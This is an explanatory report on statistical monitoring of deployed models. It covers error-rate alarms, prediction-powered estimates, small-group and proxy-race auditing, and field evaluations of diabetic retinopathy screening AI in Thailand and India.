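Suppose a model was wrong on 10% of 1,000 labeled reference cases, with an upper bound of 12.5% on its error rate. Adding a tolerance of five percentage points sets the alarm threshold at 17.5%. After 300 new labels, the observed error rate is 22%, but the lower bound is only 15%, so the monitor raises no alarm. After 800 labels, the observed rate is still 22%, but the lower bound has risen to 18%, so the monitor raises an alarm.

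Checking an ordinary confidence bound after every case would eventually produce false alarms, as repeated daily tests do. The bounds used here are wider and hold at all times simultaneously, so the operator can limit the chance of a false alarm to, say, 5%, however long monitoring continues. The labels can arrive late, but they must represent the cases the operator cares about.

In the digit experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas fed the network batches of 50 images and repeated each test 50 times. Moving the digits was the only change that consistently set off the alarm. In another experiment, they added fog to photographs at three levels, and only the thickest fog was consistently harmful. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related method, the expected delay before an alarm is shorter when the loss increases more.

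The test for drifting data uses the average error since monitoring began, so earlier cases dilute a recent rise. If the error rate is 10% for 1,000 cases and then jumps to 20%, the average reaches 15% only after another 1,000 cases. Starting a new test at every step avoids this dilution, but the guarantee then covers the average time between false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one.

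### Adding a few labels to many estimates

Prediction-powered risk monitoring, or PPRM, needs fewer labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to guess the correct answers for unlabeled cases. They then use a small labeled sample to correct the resulting estimate:

corrected error = estimated error on unlabeled cases + (true error on labeled cases − estimated error on labeled cases)

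Suppose the estimated error is 12% on the unlabeled cases. On 200 labeled cases, the estimated error is 13% and the true error is 18%. The estimate is five points too low on the labeled cases, so the corrected figure is 12% + (18% − 13%) = 17%.

The deployed model got 36 of the 200 labeled cases wrong, so the labels alone would give an error rate of 18%. The corrected figure is more precise if the second model's guesses are reasonably good. Judged by those guesses, the deployed model got 26 of the same 200 cases wrong. If 22 cases appear in both counts and there are 3,000 unlabeled cases, the usual 95% margin of error for the corrected figure is about 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for the labels alone. Matching that precision without the guesses would take about 310 labels.

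Bad guesses can make the estimate less precise than one based on the labels alone. PPRM therefore multiplies both estimated errors by a weight, η (eta), chosen from earlier data. The estimate is 17% at η = 1 and 18% at η = 0, where the guesses have no effect. Choosing the weight in advance keeps the estimate correct on average even if the second model is poor.

PPRM raises an alarm the same way as the fully labeled test and has the same kind of guarantee. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on a set of photographs with increasing noise, using one labeled and 15 unlabeled cases at each step. The average risk passed the limit at step 600. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 760, and the fully labeled test did so at about step 800. A method without labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

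In a second experiment, a small language model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its average risk passed the limit at step 280. The alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. A better second model helped, with alarms taking an average of 450 steps with GPT-4.1 and 509 with a much smaller model. These are useful but modest gains. The main settings also allowed up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit on false alarms would mean longer delays.

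Although Zhang and colleagues call the guarantee assumption-free, it requires that the labeled cases be a random sample from the same population as the unlabeled ones and that the labels be right for that population. If the second model applies A's standards to B's slang, it will estimate an error of 10%. If readers from B labeled a random sample, they would find a true error of 70%, and the correction would raise the estimate to match, but if readers from A labeled it, the estimate would stay at 10%.

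### Re-checking a random sample

The simplest way to get suitable labels is to have people check a random sample of cases. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for software that would report normal X-rays without a radiologist. UK rules currently prohibit such reporting by requiring a human to sign off every report. If the rules changed, hospitals could no longer find the software's mistakes by comparing its reports with radiologists' reports. Waiting for staff to report incidents would probably not be enough either, because staff report few problems with medical devices.

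Nash and colleagues therefore suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the software classified as normal. They don't specify a sample size. Suppose the software classifies 10,000 X-rays as normal, and radiologists read a random 1,000 of them and find two with a missed abnormality. Because they read one in ten, they estimate that the software missed 20 cases in total. If radiologists also find 1,980 abnormal X-rays among those the software passed to them, its estimated sensitivity is 1,980 / 2,000 = 99%.

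Two missed cases are too few for a precise estimate. The true number of missed cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 72, which puts sensitivity between 96.5% and 99.9%. To detect a fall from 99% to 98%, a hospital would have to re-read many more X-rays or wait longer.

The radiologists also need an agreed definition of "normal", since old scars or the expected effects of surgery may count as normal in one study and not in another. They should preferably not know which X-rays the software has called normal, because that could make them less careful. Mixing the sample into their ordinary work would help conceal this. Nash and colleagues suggest that a random supply of normal X-rays could also keep radiologists in practice at recognising them.

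Staff can find mistakes faster by checking the cases where a model is least certain, which Dolin and colleagues discuss as active learning. But the operator must then adjust for the uneven sampling. Suppose staff check all 100 uncertain cases and find 30 errors, then check 100 of the 900 confident ones and find two. The raw error rate is 32 / 200 = 16%. Each confident case checked represents nine, so the correct estimate for all 1,000 cases is (30 + 18) / 1,000 = 4.8%. Staff must also check some confident answers at random, because a model can be entirely confident about a word whose meaning has changed.

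### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Some labels arrive without extra work, but late. A lender learns about a default months after approving a loan, and the streaming service in the earlier example waits 37 days to learn whether a subscriber has left. Dolin and colleagues mention proxy targets that are available sooner, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. The operator has to keep checking that these proxies still track the real outcome.

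The outcomes that arrive first may also be unrepresentative. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 three-year loans, of which 100 will end in default. In the first year, 60 borrowers default and 100 repay early. The default rate is 38% among these 160 finished loans, but it will be 10% across all 1,000. Leest and colleagues limited their loan data to reduce this kind of bias. A bank can avoid it by judging every loan at the same age, for example by counting defaults within 12 months. In this case, that rate is 6%.

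Decisions based on the model prevent other outcomes from being observed. A bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If the model wrongly rates one community as risky, the bank rejects applicants from that community and collects no evidence of the error.

The sepsis example shows how large this bias can be. The model flagged 30 of the 50 patients who developed sepsis. If doctors tested only flagged patients, the records would contain 30 cases, all of them flagged, and sensitivity would appear to be 100% instead of 60%. PPRM would not correct this, because its labeled sample would also contain no unflagged patients. Testing a random 175 of the 875 unflagged patients would find about four cases. Because this tests one in five of them, multiplying by five gives the correct estimate of 20 missed cases.

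A lender can approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject to see whether they repay, if it can afford the losses. Random checks are harder to justify when the check can hurt people, as a biopsy can.

A model can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose doctors respond to the 30 correct flags and prevent sepsis in ten of those patients. The records now show 20 correct flags out of 125, so the positive predictive value appears to be 16% instead of 24%, and sensitivity appears to be 20 / 40 = 50% instead of 60%. Both figures would fall further if treatment prevented more of the flagged cases.

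Re-checking the records can't fix this, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the ten patients without treatment. A hospital can run the model silently and measure its accuracy before letting it influence care, as the breast-screening team did. Once the model is in use, the hospital could withhold a random share of alerts, but this would be hard to defend if the alerts save lives. It may be better to check the model against something that treatment can't alter, such as a blood sample taken before the alert.

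## Monitoring small and unrecorded groups

A hospital may have enough labels to track its model's overall error rate but far too few to notice that the model performs poorly for one small community. Often the hospital doesn't know which patients belong to that community.

### How many labels a small group needs

Suppose a model has a 10% error rate in every group, and one group makes up 5% of cases. If that group's error rate doubles to 20%, the overall error rate rises only to 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 20% = 10.5%.

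The number of labels needed to detect a rise from a known error rate p₀ to a new rate p₁ is roughly:

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real rise (80% power).

| What the hospital does | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Labels cases from the group only | 86 |
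| Labels random cases until it has 86 from the group | About 1,700 |
| Watches only the overall error rate | About 28,600 |

The average is a poor guide because averaging makes the rise 20 times smaller. The formula squares the size of the rise, so the number of labels needed is more than 300 times larger.

The remedy is stratified sampling, or labeling a set number of cases from each group. If three groups make up 75%, 20% and 5% of patients, labeling 86 cases from each takes 258 labels, while a random sample would need about 1,700 to include about 86 from the smallest group. The hospital then has to weight each group's results by its share of patients to get the overall error rate.

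The hospital can manage with 86 labels only if it knows the group's old error rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from a sample of the same size, it needs about 200 labels from before the change and 200 from after. Checking sensitivity takes even longer, because only patients with sepsis count. If the model goes from missing 10% of the group's sepsis cases to missing 20%, the hospital needs 86 of those cases to detect the change. If 5% of patients develop sepsis, collecting 86 cases takes about 1,700 patients from the group, or about 34,000 patients in all.

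### Choosing the groups

Discrimination law usually supplies the first list of groups, such as race, sex, age and disability. These categories let a regulator compare organisations, but they can miss divisions that matter locally. A list written for the United States omits caste, for example. For a moderation model, dialect may matter more than nationality. Clinics are also useful groups, because most records already name the clinic, and a new blood analyser or local diagnostic habit tends to affect all of a clinic's patients.

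In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested a method for auditing clinical risk models on simulated patients, using 15 characteristics that included income, insurance and housing. Error rates differed most between areas with different levels of deprivation, by an average of 54 percentage points, compared with 27 for race and 3 for sex. The simulation included social disparities by design, so these figures don't measure gaps among real patients, but they show how an audit limited to race and sex could miss the largest gaps.

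Errors can also fall on people who share two characteristics. In this invented example, the four groups are the same size:

| Error rate | Under 65 | 65 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Men | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Everyone | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The model makes three times as many errors for older women as for older men, but comparing women with men, and then older people with younger ones, would show no gap.

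Checking every combination of characteristics quickly produces groups with too little data. Roy and colleagues simulated populations of 12,000 patients each, but the test data included only 30 who were both Black and uninsured. Combinations of race and insurance had the largest average gap, at 70 percentage points, but the smallest combination averaged three patients with the disease. By the researchers' formula, a gap would have had to exceed 100 points to be detected reliably, and no gap can be that large. They reported the 70-point gap but did not claim it as a finding.

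Software can also search for groups that nobody thought to list. One way is to train a decision tree, which repeatedly splits cases by simple questions, to predict which cases the deployed model gets wrong. The tree might show that errors cluster among patients over 70 who arrived by ambulance without a recent blood test. This method can reveal a failure that spans every legal category, but it can find only groups that the recorded data can describe.

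The search will also turn up groups that look bad by chance. If a model's error rate is 10% everywhere, a group of 50 cases has about a 2.5% chance of showing an error rate of 20% or more. A search through 1,000 such groups would find about 25 with error rates that high. The hospital should treat each group it finds as unconfirmed until it has tested the model on newly labeled cases from that group.

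### Testing many groups at once

Testing many groups chosen in advance creates the same problem as testing many features. With 20 groups, the Bonferroni correction raises the number of labels needed per group from 86 to about 155.

Roy and colleagues used a less strict rule, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises with its rank. For 20 groups, the limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01 and so on. The monitor finds the largest p-value within its limit, then flags the group it belongs to and every group ranked before it. If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.009 and the rest are large, it flags four groups, whereas Bonferroni flags one. In return, the hospital accepts that up to 5% of its flags will be false on average, if the tests are independent.

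When groups are small, a monitoring test may miss real differences between them. In the simulation, error rates differed between age groups by 11 points on average, but the difference was not statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases. By the researchers' formula, the test could reliably detect a gap between age groups only if it reached about 33 points. They sensibly recommend reporting this smallest detectable gap beside every result, though their formula gives only a rough guide. The gap between richer and poorer areas was 54 points, below the formula's minimum of 67, yet it was significant for all 16 diseases.

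*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes a standard test for large groups and a Bayesian analysis for small ones, which gives a range of plausible gaps. The method also identifies a "no-power zone", where a group is too small for the data to show unfairness. A dashboard should mark such a group "unknown", because a green light would suggest that someone had checked for unfairness.

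Some teams leave out groups below a minimum size. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested a fairness correction on 14 combinations of model and dataset with large gaps. The correction failed to narrow the gap in five. All five results reversed when Narla either set a minimum group size or chose the correction's thresholds on separate data. A few people can evidently determine the largest gap in a report. But a minimum size removes those people from monitoring, so somebody should read their cases individually.

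Pooling is a compromise that moves a small group's estimate towards the overall rate:

pooled rate = (errors in the group + m × overall rate) / (cases in the group + m)

Here m sets how strongly a group's rate is pulled toward the overall rate, and is usually estimated from how much groups differ. Suppose the overall error rate is 10% and m is 40. A group with six errors in 20 cases has a raw rate of 30% and a pooled rate of (6 + 4) / 60 = 17%. A group with 120 errors in 400 cases has the same raw rate but a pooled rate of 28%.

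Pooling prevents a few unlucky cases from sending a small group to the top of the list, but it also makes a real failure in a small group look milder. Pooled rates are therefore useful for deciding which groups to investigate first, but a low pooled rate doesn't establish that a group is safe. The hospital can also combine several months of a group's data, though it would then notice a failure later.

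### Following a group's error gap over time

Roy and colleagues also applied CUSUM, the running total described earlier, to the gap between patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid and patients with commercial insurance. The gap was the larger of the two differences in true and false positive rates, and the monitor recalculated it for each window of 1,200 patients. After 20 windows, the researchers began to lower the model's scores for sick patients in the disadvantaged group, so that it missed more of them.

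This test covered 16 diseases in each of three simulated populations, for a total of 48 runs. The alarm limit was a multiple of the gap's usual standard deviation.

| Alarm limit | Changes detected | Average delay | False alarms | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows | 59 | 10 windows |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows | 27 | 21 windows |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows | 11 | 52 windows |

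At the middle setting, the model scored about 3,000 patients on average between the start of a change and the alarm. The average leaves out the eight changes that the monitor never detected.

All 27 false alarms at that setting came from one simulated population, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. In the second population, the gap varied more from window to window before the change, which raised the alarm limit and made the change harder to detect. A limit that works in one hospital may therefore fail in another. Roy and colleagues say each operator should choose an acceptable false-alarm rate and set the limit using its own stable data, and they recommend no default.

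The results come from synthetic data and do not establish clinical validity. Real monitoring of small groups would probably be slower. The disadvantaged group made up about 30% of patients, or 360 in each window. A group making up 5% would have 60 patients per window, of whom about 10 to 23 would be sick at the simulated disease rates. The reported delays also exclude any wait for outcomes.

### Tracing a change in predictions to subgroups

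When a model's average prediction changes, operators may want to know which groups account for it. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) uses a decision tree to define subgroups and divides the change among shifts in the make-up of the population.

Suppose a model flags 5% of patients under 65, 15% of older patients who live at home and 40% of older patients in nursing homes. The share of patients aged 65 or over rises from 30% to 40%, and the share of those older patients who live in nursing homes rises from 10% to 30%. To separate the two effects, the method calculates the flag rate with each change alone and with both:

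| Changes included | Flag rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 8.75% |
| More older patients | 10.00% |
| More of the older patients in nursing homes | 10.25% |
| Both | 12.00% |

The age change raises the rate by 1.25 points if it is added first and by 1.75 if it is added second, an average of 1.5. The nursing-home change raises it by 1.5 points if added first and by 2 if added second, an average of 1.75. These averages, called Shapley values, add up to the whole rise of 3.25 points.

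For a neural network or other complex model, the method approximates the model with a simple tree and reports how much of the change the tree leaves unexplained. Bewley and colleagues tested four kinds of model on 250 shifts between US states and years, using the same family of Census tasks as the earlier income experiments. For each kind of model, less than 6% of the change was unexplained on average.

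The method can link a change in predictions to a change in the make-up of the data, but it cannot explain why the data changed. In a test on breast-cancer records, the share of cases predicted to be malignant fell by 25 percentage points between an early batch and later ones. The method attributed most of the fall to an increase in cases with a low score for one feature of the cell nucleus. Bewley and colleagues acknowledge that it could not establish whether the disease or the testing had changed.

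ShapShift also explains changes in predictions, not errors, so it cannot explain a pure concept shift, which leaves predictions unchanged. Because it divides up a change in an average, a small group will rarely account for much of the total, even if the change matters a great deal to that group.

### When nobody has recorded the group

In the examples so far, the hospital has known who belongs to each group. Many organisations don't, sometimes because the law forbids them to ask. US lenders, for example, must not discriminate by race, but they are generally barred from collecting applicants' race except for mortgages (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*).

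The most direct solution, where it is legal, is to ask people which group they belong to and let them decline. Many will decline. Only about a quarter of borrowers in the Paycheck Protection Program, a US loan scheme for small businesses during the pandemic, disclosed their race. Those who answer may also have had different experiences from those who don't. Suppose a model is wrong about 200 of a group's 1,000 members. If 30% of the people it got right report their group but only 10% of the people it got wrong do, the records will contain 240 correct cases and 20 errors, so the group's error rate will appear to be about 8% instead of 20%. Asking before the model makes its decision avoids this bias, though people who distrust the organisation may still decline to answer.

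Analysts can also estimate an unrecorded group's error rate from area data, but the estimate can be wrong if the areas differ in other ways. If the error rate is 11% in a district where 10% of residents belong to the group, and 16% in one where 60% do, a straight line through the two points implies error rates of 20% for the group and 10% for everyone else. But the second district's clinic might have an older scanner that raises the error rate to 16% for all its patients. The district figures would then be the same, with no gap between groups within either district.

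The usual method in the United States for estimating a person's race from their name, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses the racial make-up of people with the same surname and of the person's neighbourhood. In a simplified example with two groups, suppose group A makes up 15% of the country, 30% of people with a certain surname and half of a certain neighbourhood. The odds of belonging to A are 5.7 times as high in that neighbourhood as nationally. Multiplying the surname's odds of 30:70 by 5.7 gives a 71% probability that a person with that surname who lives there belongs to A. The method assumes that, within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live, which isn't quite true, since relatives often live near each other.

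BISG also needs official tables of names by race, which few countries have. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) replaces the tables with lists of typical names for each group, which experts or a language model can write. Software groups similar names, then compares where those names are common with where each group lives. This comparison corrects some of the lists' mistakes. For example, a language model listed "Lee" as an Asian surname, but most Florida voters with that surname are White or Black. The method also worked well on Lebanon's voter registry, which records religious sect, so this kind of monitoring no longer has to be limited to American racial categories.

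### How accurate the guesses are

Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025), in *STRATA*, trained a neural network to infer race from the letters of a name and 13 Census facts about the neighbourhood. In a corrected version of the paper, they tested it on 981,288 voters in Florida, Georgia and North Carolina who had reported their own race. It was right 88.8% of the time, but accuracy varied greatly by group:

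| Self-reported group | Share labeled correctly |
|---|---|
| White | 95% |
| Hispanic | 88% |
| Black | 80% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 71% |
| Other | 6% |

"Other" included Native Americans, whom the model almost never identified. A monitor that relied on it could not follow them at all.

STRATA wrongly labeled 17.8% of non-White voters as White, compared with 28.0% for BISG, although BISG gave an answer for only 90% of voters. Chalavadi and colleagues reported 41.8% for BISG in the original version of their paper, but have retracted that figure because it came from a different experiment. They also sell STRATA.

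### How wrong labels change a measured gap

Wrong labels mix the groups together, which usually makes them look more alike. Chasalow and colleagues give a formula for two groups, which amounts to:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of wrong labels in one group − share of wrong labels in the other)

Counting only Black and White voters, 11% of those STRATA labeled Black were White, and 5% of those it labeled White were Black. If a deployed model's true error rates were 20% for Black people and 10% for White people, a monitor using these labels would measure 18.9% and 10.5%, a gap of 8.4 percentage points instead of 10.

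The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, labeling mistakes are unrelated to the outcome. When they are related, the measured gap can be too large. Xin and colleagues matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters to the average car-insurance premium for a standard driver of their age and sex in their postal area. The average premium was $2.66 a month higher for voters who reported being Black than for those who reported being White. Labeling mistakes that met the assumption would have reduced the measured gap to $1.71, but with labels inferred from names and places, the gap was $3.42.

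The likely reason is that the labels and the premiums both depend on where people live. The method labeled 32% of Black voters White, and these mistakes varied with the racial make-up and wealth of the area. The people it labeled Black probably lived disproportionately in places with high premiums. After adjusting for age, sex, local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger with inferred race ($2.27) than with self-reported race ($1.74).

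Keeping each person's group probabilities, instead of assigning a single label, helps in estimating group sizes. Single labels from STRATA put only 2,509 voters in the "Other" group, which actually had 26,130. Summing the probabilities gave 30,666, and every group's estimated share was within half a percentage point of its true share.

Probabilities don't automatically give the right gap, however. Suppose half of all patients have names that make them 80% likely to belong to group A, and the other half have names that make them 20% likely. The deployed model's true error rates are 20% for A and 10% for B, so it is wrong for 18% of the first half and 12% of the second:

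| Method | Error rate for A | Error rate for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give each person the likelier label | 18% | 12% | 6 points |
| Weight each person by probability | 16.8% | 13.2% | 3.6 points |
| Solve for the two error rates | 20% | 10% | 10 points |

The last method uses the equations 0.8a + 0.2b = 18% and 0.2a + 0.8b = 12%, where a and b are the error rates for A and B. Chasalow and colleagues recommend a more elaborate method based on a similar idea. It assumes that a person's name has no bearing on the outcome once we account for group and place. This is plausible for a model that reads X-rays, but less so for one that screens job applications that include names.

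### Privacy and the need to measure

People may have good reasons not to want their caste, sect or race recorded. A hospital's list could leak, or a later government could demand it. Another objection to inferring identity is that it assigns people one they chose not to disclose and may not accept. Software that estimates a person's sect from a name can help find discrimination, but people can also use it to discriminate. Chalavadi and colleagues warn that people could use such tools to profile groups or to make a discriminatory business look compliant, and they say that nobody should use STRATA for decisions about individuals.

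Nobody can correct a gap in error rates between groups without first measuring it. Removing race from a model's inputs doesn't remove the gap, because other inputs carry much of the same information. Deleting race from the records makes the gap harder to find, and the people affected by the errors then have to prove the problem without data.

This reply justifies measuring gaps, but not permanently labeling everyone. Detecting a doubling of a group's error rate takes 86 labeled cases, or a few hundred if the old rate is also uncertain, so a hospital could ask a sample of patients to voluntarily disclose their group, for monitoring only. It could store the answers separately from medical records and publish only totals. The volunteers might still be unrepresentative, and in a very small group even a total could identify someone. Where belonging to a group puts people in danger, those risks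 may outweigh the benefit of measuring the gap, especially if nobody has committed to fixing it.

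## Evidence from local tests, users and affected communities

Even a hospital that labels every case and knows every patient's group can miss some failures, because its logs contain only what somebody decided to record. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes two failures in India that a log would show only as an answered question and a finished lesson plan. Experts working on VetBot, a chatbot that advises farmers on animal health, found that it answered questions about lambs with treatments for goats, because the Tamil word for a lamb contains the word for a goat. In another project, teachers would not use AI-written lesson plans, however good, unless the plans followed the format their state required.

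If members of a community with a high error rate give up on a service, the overall error rate falls, even though the model hasn't improved for anyone.

Other harms do not appear in the recorded outcome. A patient who travels to an unnecessary second examination may lose a day's pay, but the record shows only a referral.

Screening for diabetic retinopathy is a good test case because researchers have observed clinics using a Google system and measured the system's accuracy. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if doctors don't treat it early. To screen for it, a health worker photographs the back of each eye, and a specialist or a model checks the photographs for signs of damage.

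### Local validation before launch

To validate a model locally, a team collects recent cases from the place where it plans to use the model. Experts label the cases without seeing the model's answers, and the team compares their labels with the model's answers, overall and by group.

*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* did this with several AI tools for public clinics in India. Sensitivity ranged from 60% to 98% and specificity from 14% to 96%. The other published figures imply that about 27.5% of the patients had the disease, and that the tool with the highest sensitivity also had the lowest specificity. For 1,000 such patients, it compares with AI-3, the most accurate tool, as follows:

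| | AI-3 | Most sensitive tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 68.3% | 97.7% |
| Specificity | 96.0% | 14.3% |
| Missed cases | 87 | 6 |
| False flags | 29 | 622 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 37% |

AI-3 would miss almost a third of the cases, and the other tool would refer 89% of all patients to a specialist. Neither tool meets the US regulator's benchmark from the trial of an earlier tool, which was 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity.

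A skilled research optometrist took the photographs used to evaluate the study's best tool, so ordinary clinic staff might get worse results. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* shows how much this can matter. The developers had built that system on hospital photographs of dilated eyes. Field workers went from house to house in 20 regions of India and photographed 11,199 people with handheld cameras, without dilating their pupils. On these photographs, the system correctly classified only 63% of the eyes that needed a referral. A local test should therefore use the cameras and the people that the service will rely on.

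Local data can also show that a tool's categories don't match those used locally. Dobson, Jin and Whittaker (2026), in *Implementation of artificial intelligence in healthcare in Aotearoa New Zealand*, describe a pilot at seven clinics serving Pacific communities. The team first tried two commercial tools on existing New Zealand retinal photographs. The test revealed problems with differences in retinal pigmentation, even though one tool's developer had used New Zealand data. New Zealand also grades retinopathy on its own scale, which doesn't map directly onto the American and British standards that most tools use.

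The test on old photographs couldn't show what would happen when lay health workers started taking new ones. Some of these weren't good enough for the software to use, so some patients had to be called back. The workers needed several weeks of on-site help before they felt confident.

Local validation uses expert time more than any other resource. Testing a model on a rare condition or a small group requires many labels. For example, if 3.7% of patients have severe disease, a clinic needs about 1,350 patients to find 50 cases.

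### Silent running beside existing practice

In silent running, which the breast-screening team used in London, the model processes live cases but staff don't see its answers, so care doesn't change. The team later compares those answers with the staff's decisions and the patients' outcomes.

Someone has to judge the cases where the model and the staff disagree, because the staff may be wrong. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) shows how often that can happen. The study used Google's system on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand. It was not a silent run, because patients got their results at once. Regional retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard, and a separate panel of specialists then provided the reference answers.

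The system caught 91.4% of patients with vision-threatening disease, and the regional specialists caught 84.8%. Specificity was about 95% for both. So for every 100 patients with the disease, the system caught at least six whom the specialists missed. If the team had treated the specialists' answers as correct, those cases would have counted as false alarms.

Reviewing only the cases where the model and the staff disagree takes less work, but it misses cases where both made the same mistake. The team also needs a rule for what to do when the silent model flags a serious case that the staff missed. Telling the doctor protects the patient, though the run is then no longer silent for that case.

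A silent run also can't show how people respond to the model. A silent run in Thailand would have counted the photographs the system rejected as unreadable, but no patient would have had to travel because of a rejection.

### Field observation in Thai clinics

Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retina specialists in 2020, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses sent photographs away, and an answer could take ten weeks. Google's system could in principle give one in less than ten minutes.

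Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) visited 11 clinics over eight months for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. They interviewed nurses and watched them screen patients.

In Thailand, an AI system for diabetic retinopathy screening rejected more than a fifth of the images. The developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject anything below a certain standard, but nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* puts the share of images rejected in Thailand at 8% to 39%.

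At first, every patient whose photograph was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing photographs, and rejections frustrated them when they believed the eye was healthy. Slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours. According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because of the possible travel, time and cost.

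The observers also saw benefits. The system helped nurses identify a positive result immediately and refer the patient sooner.

The visits led to a correction during the study. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team stopped automatically referring patients whose images were unreadable. Instead, eye specialists reviewed the image alongside the patient's medical records to decide whether the trip was necessary.

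The method is labor-intensive, requiring eight months of visits to cover 11 clinics, and it can't estimate how many cases the model misses. The researchers interviewed nurses rather than patients, so much of the evidence about patients' hardship is second-hand. Several of the researchers worked for Google, though the findings were unfavorable to its product.

### Later monitoring in India

Google's system has since screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample about once a quarter from January 2019 to July 2023. The sample included one photograph from each of 4,537 patients at 45 sites. Three American ophthalmologists graded every photograph, and the team kept only those on which all three agreed.

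For severe disease, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity was 96.4%. The system underestimated four severe cases but still rated them serious enough for referral. For the wider category of sight-threatening disease, sensitivity was 95.9%.

These figures cover only readable photographs. The system rejected 20.9% of the sample, while the graders found 13.1% unreadable, so the system rejected at least 351 photographs that the graders could read. At the same rate, about 46,000 of the 600,000 patients would have had a readable photograph rejected. The clinics referred patients with unreadable images, so many of those people may have made an unnecessary trip.

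The two kinds of evidence fit together well:

| | Observation in Thailand | Statistics in India |
|---|---|---|
| Sight-threatening cases caught | Not measured | 95.9% |
| Images rejected | More than a fifth | 20.9% |
| Who or what was affected | Clinics with poor lighting | 32.5% of patients over 60, 14.9% of others |
| Effect on patients | Extra trips, lost work and worry | Not measured |

A visitor to a few clinics would struggle to establish that rejection was twice as common among older patients. The Indian figures, however, don't show how a rejection affects someone who can't easily take another day off work.

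Dropping photographs on which the graders disagreed probably made the system look somewhat better, because those photographs are likely to be the hardest. The main results also pool more than four years of data. The sample contained 146 severe cases, or about eight per quarter. If sensitivity had fallen to 80% for one quarter, the graders would typically have found one or two missed cases instead of none, a difference that could easily be chance. The study is good evidence that the system worked well overall, but a sample of this size would be slow to reveal a new fault.

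Brant and colleagues call the process costly. Three readings of each photograph come to about 13,600 in total, before any discussion of disagreements. They still recommend that companies publish such data.

They also estimate that the system led to referrals for at least 22,200 people with severe disease, but a referral helps only if the patient gets treatment. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, made this point about the Thai accuracy study, writing that immediate results had not been shown to improve attendance and that specialist care might not be available even for patients who sought it.

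### What makes a system fit its setting

Dennison and colleagues looked for common problems across eight AI projects in health, farming, education and law, covering seven countries and 18 languages. In June and July 2025, they interviewed ten developers and seven experts in those fields. They grouped what they heard into six factors:

- Language: FarmerChat, which advises farmers, could confuse "mushroom" with "masoor", a red lentil, and so give advice about the wrong crop.
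- Institution: In Andhra Pradesh, where the state government promotes natural farming, FarmerChat draws only on the state's own documents.
- Safety: PROMPTS, a service for mothers in Africa, passes medical questions to human staff.
- Task: The makers of ReadAI, which assesses children's reading, trained it on noise-free recordings. It did badly in real surroundings, and they had to collect new recordings.
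- End-user demography: PROMPTS works by text message so that women with basic phones can use it.
- Domain: Local experts decide what counts as a correct answer, such as the right treatment for a lamb.

Many of these problems appeared only when people started using the systems, so Dennison and colleagues recommend starting with small launches. The list is a useful guide to what a local team should check, but it doesn't show how much each factor matters. The researchers interviewed no farmers, patients or pupils, and chose only projects that had reached users. Two of the four researchers had helped build three of the systems, though neither took part in the interviews.

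Local experts on a project may not look for every kind of harm. The teams checked for inaccurate and openly dangerous answers but lacked the time and money to look for biases related to culture, caste and identity.

### Tests and reports from users

Users can sometimes test a system themselves. In September 2020, Twitter users suspected that the site's photo-cropping software favoured white faces. They posted tall images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other, swapped the faces, and compared the previews. Twitter's researchers then ran a larger test and reported in 2021 that the software departed from equal treatment by 4% in favour of white people and by 8% in favour of women. The company started showing ordinary photographs uncropped.

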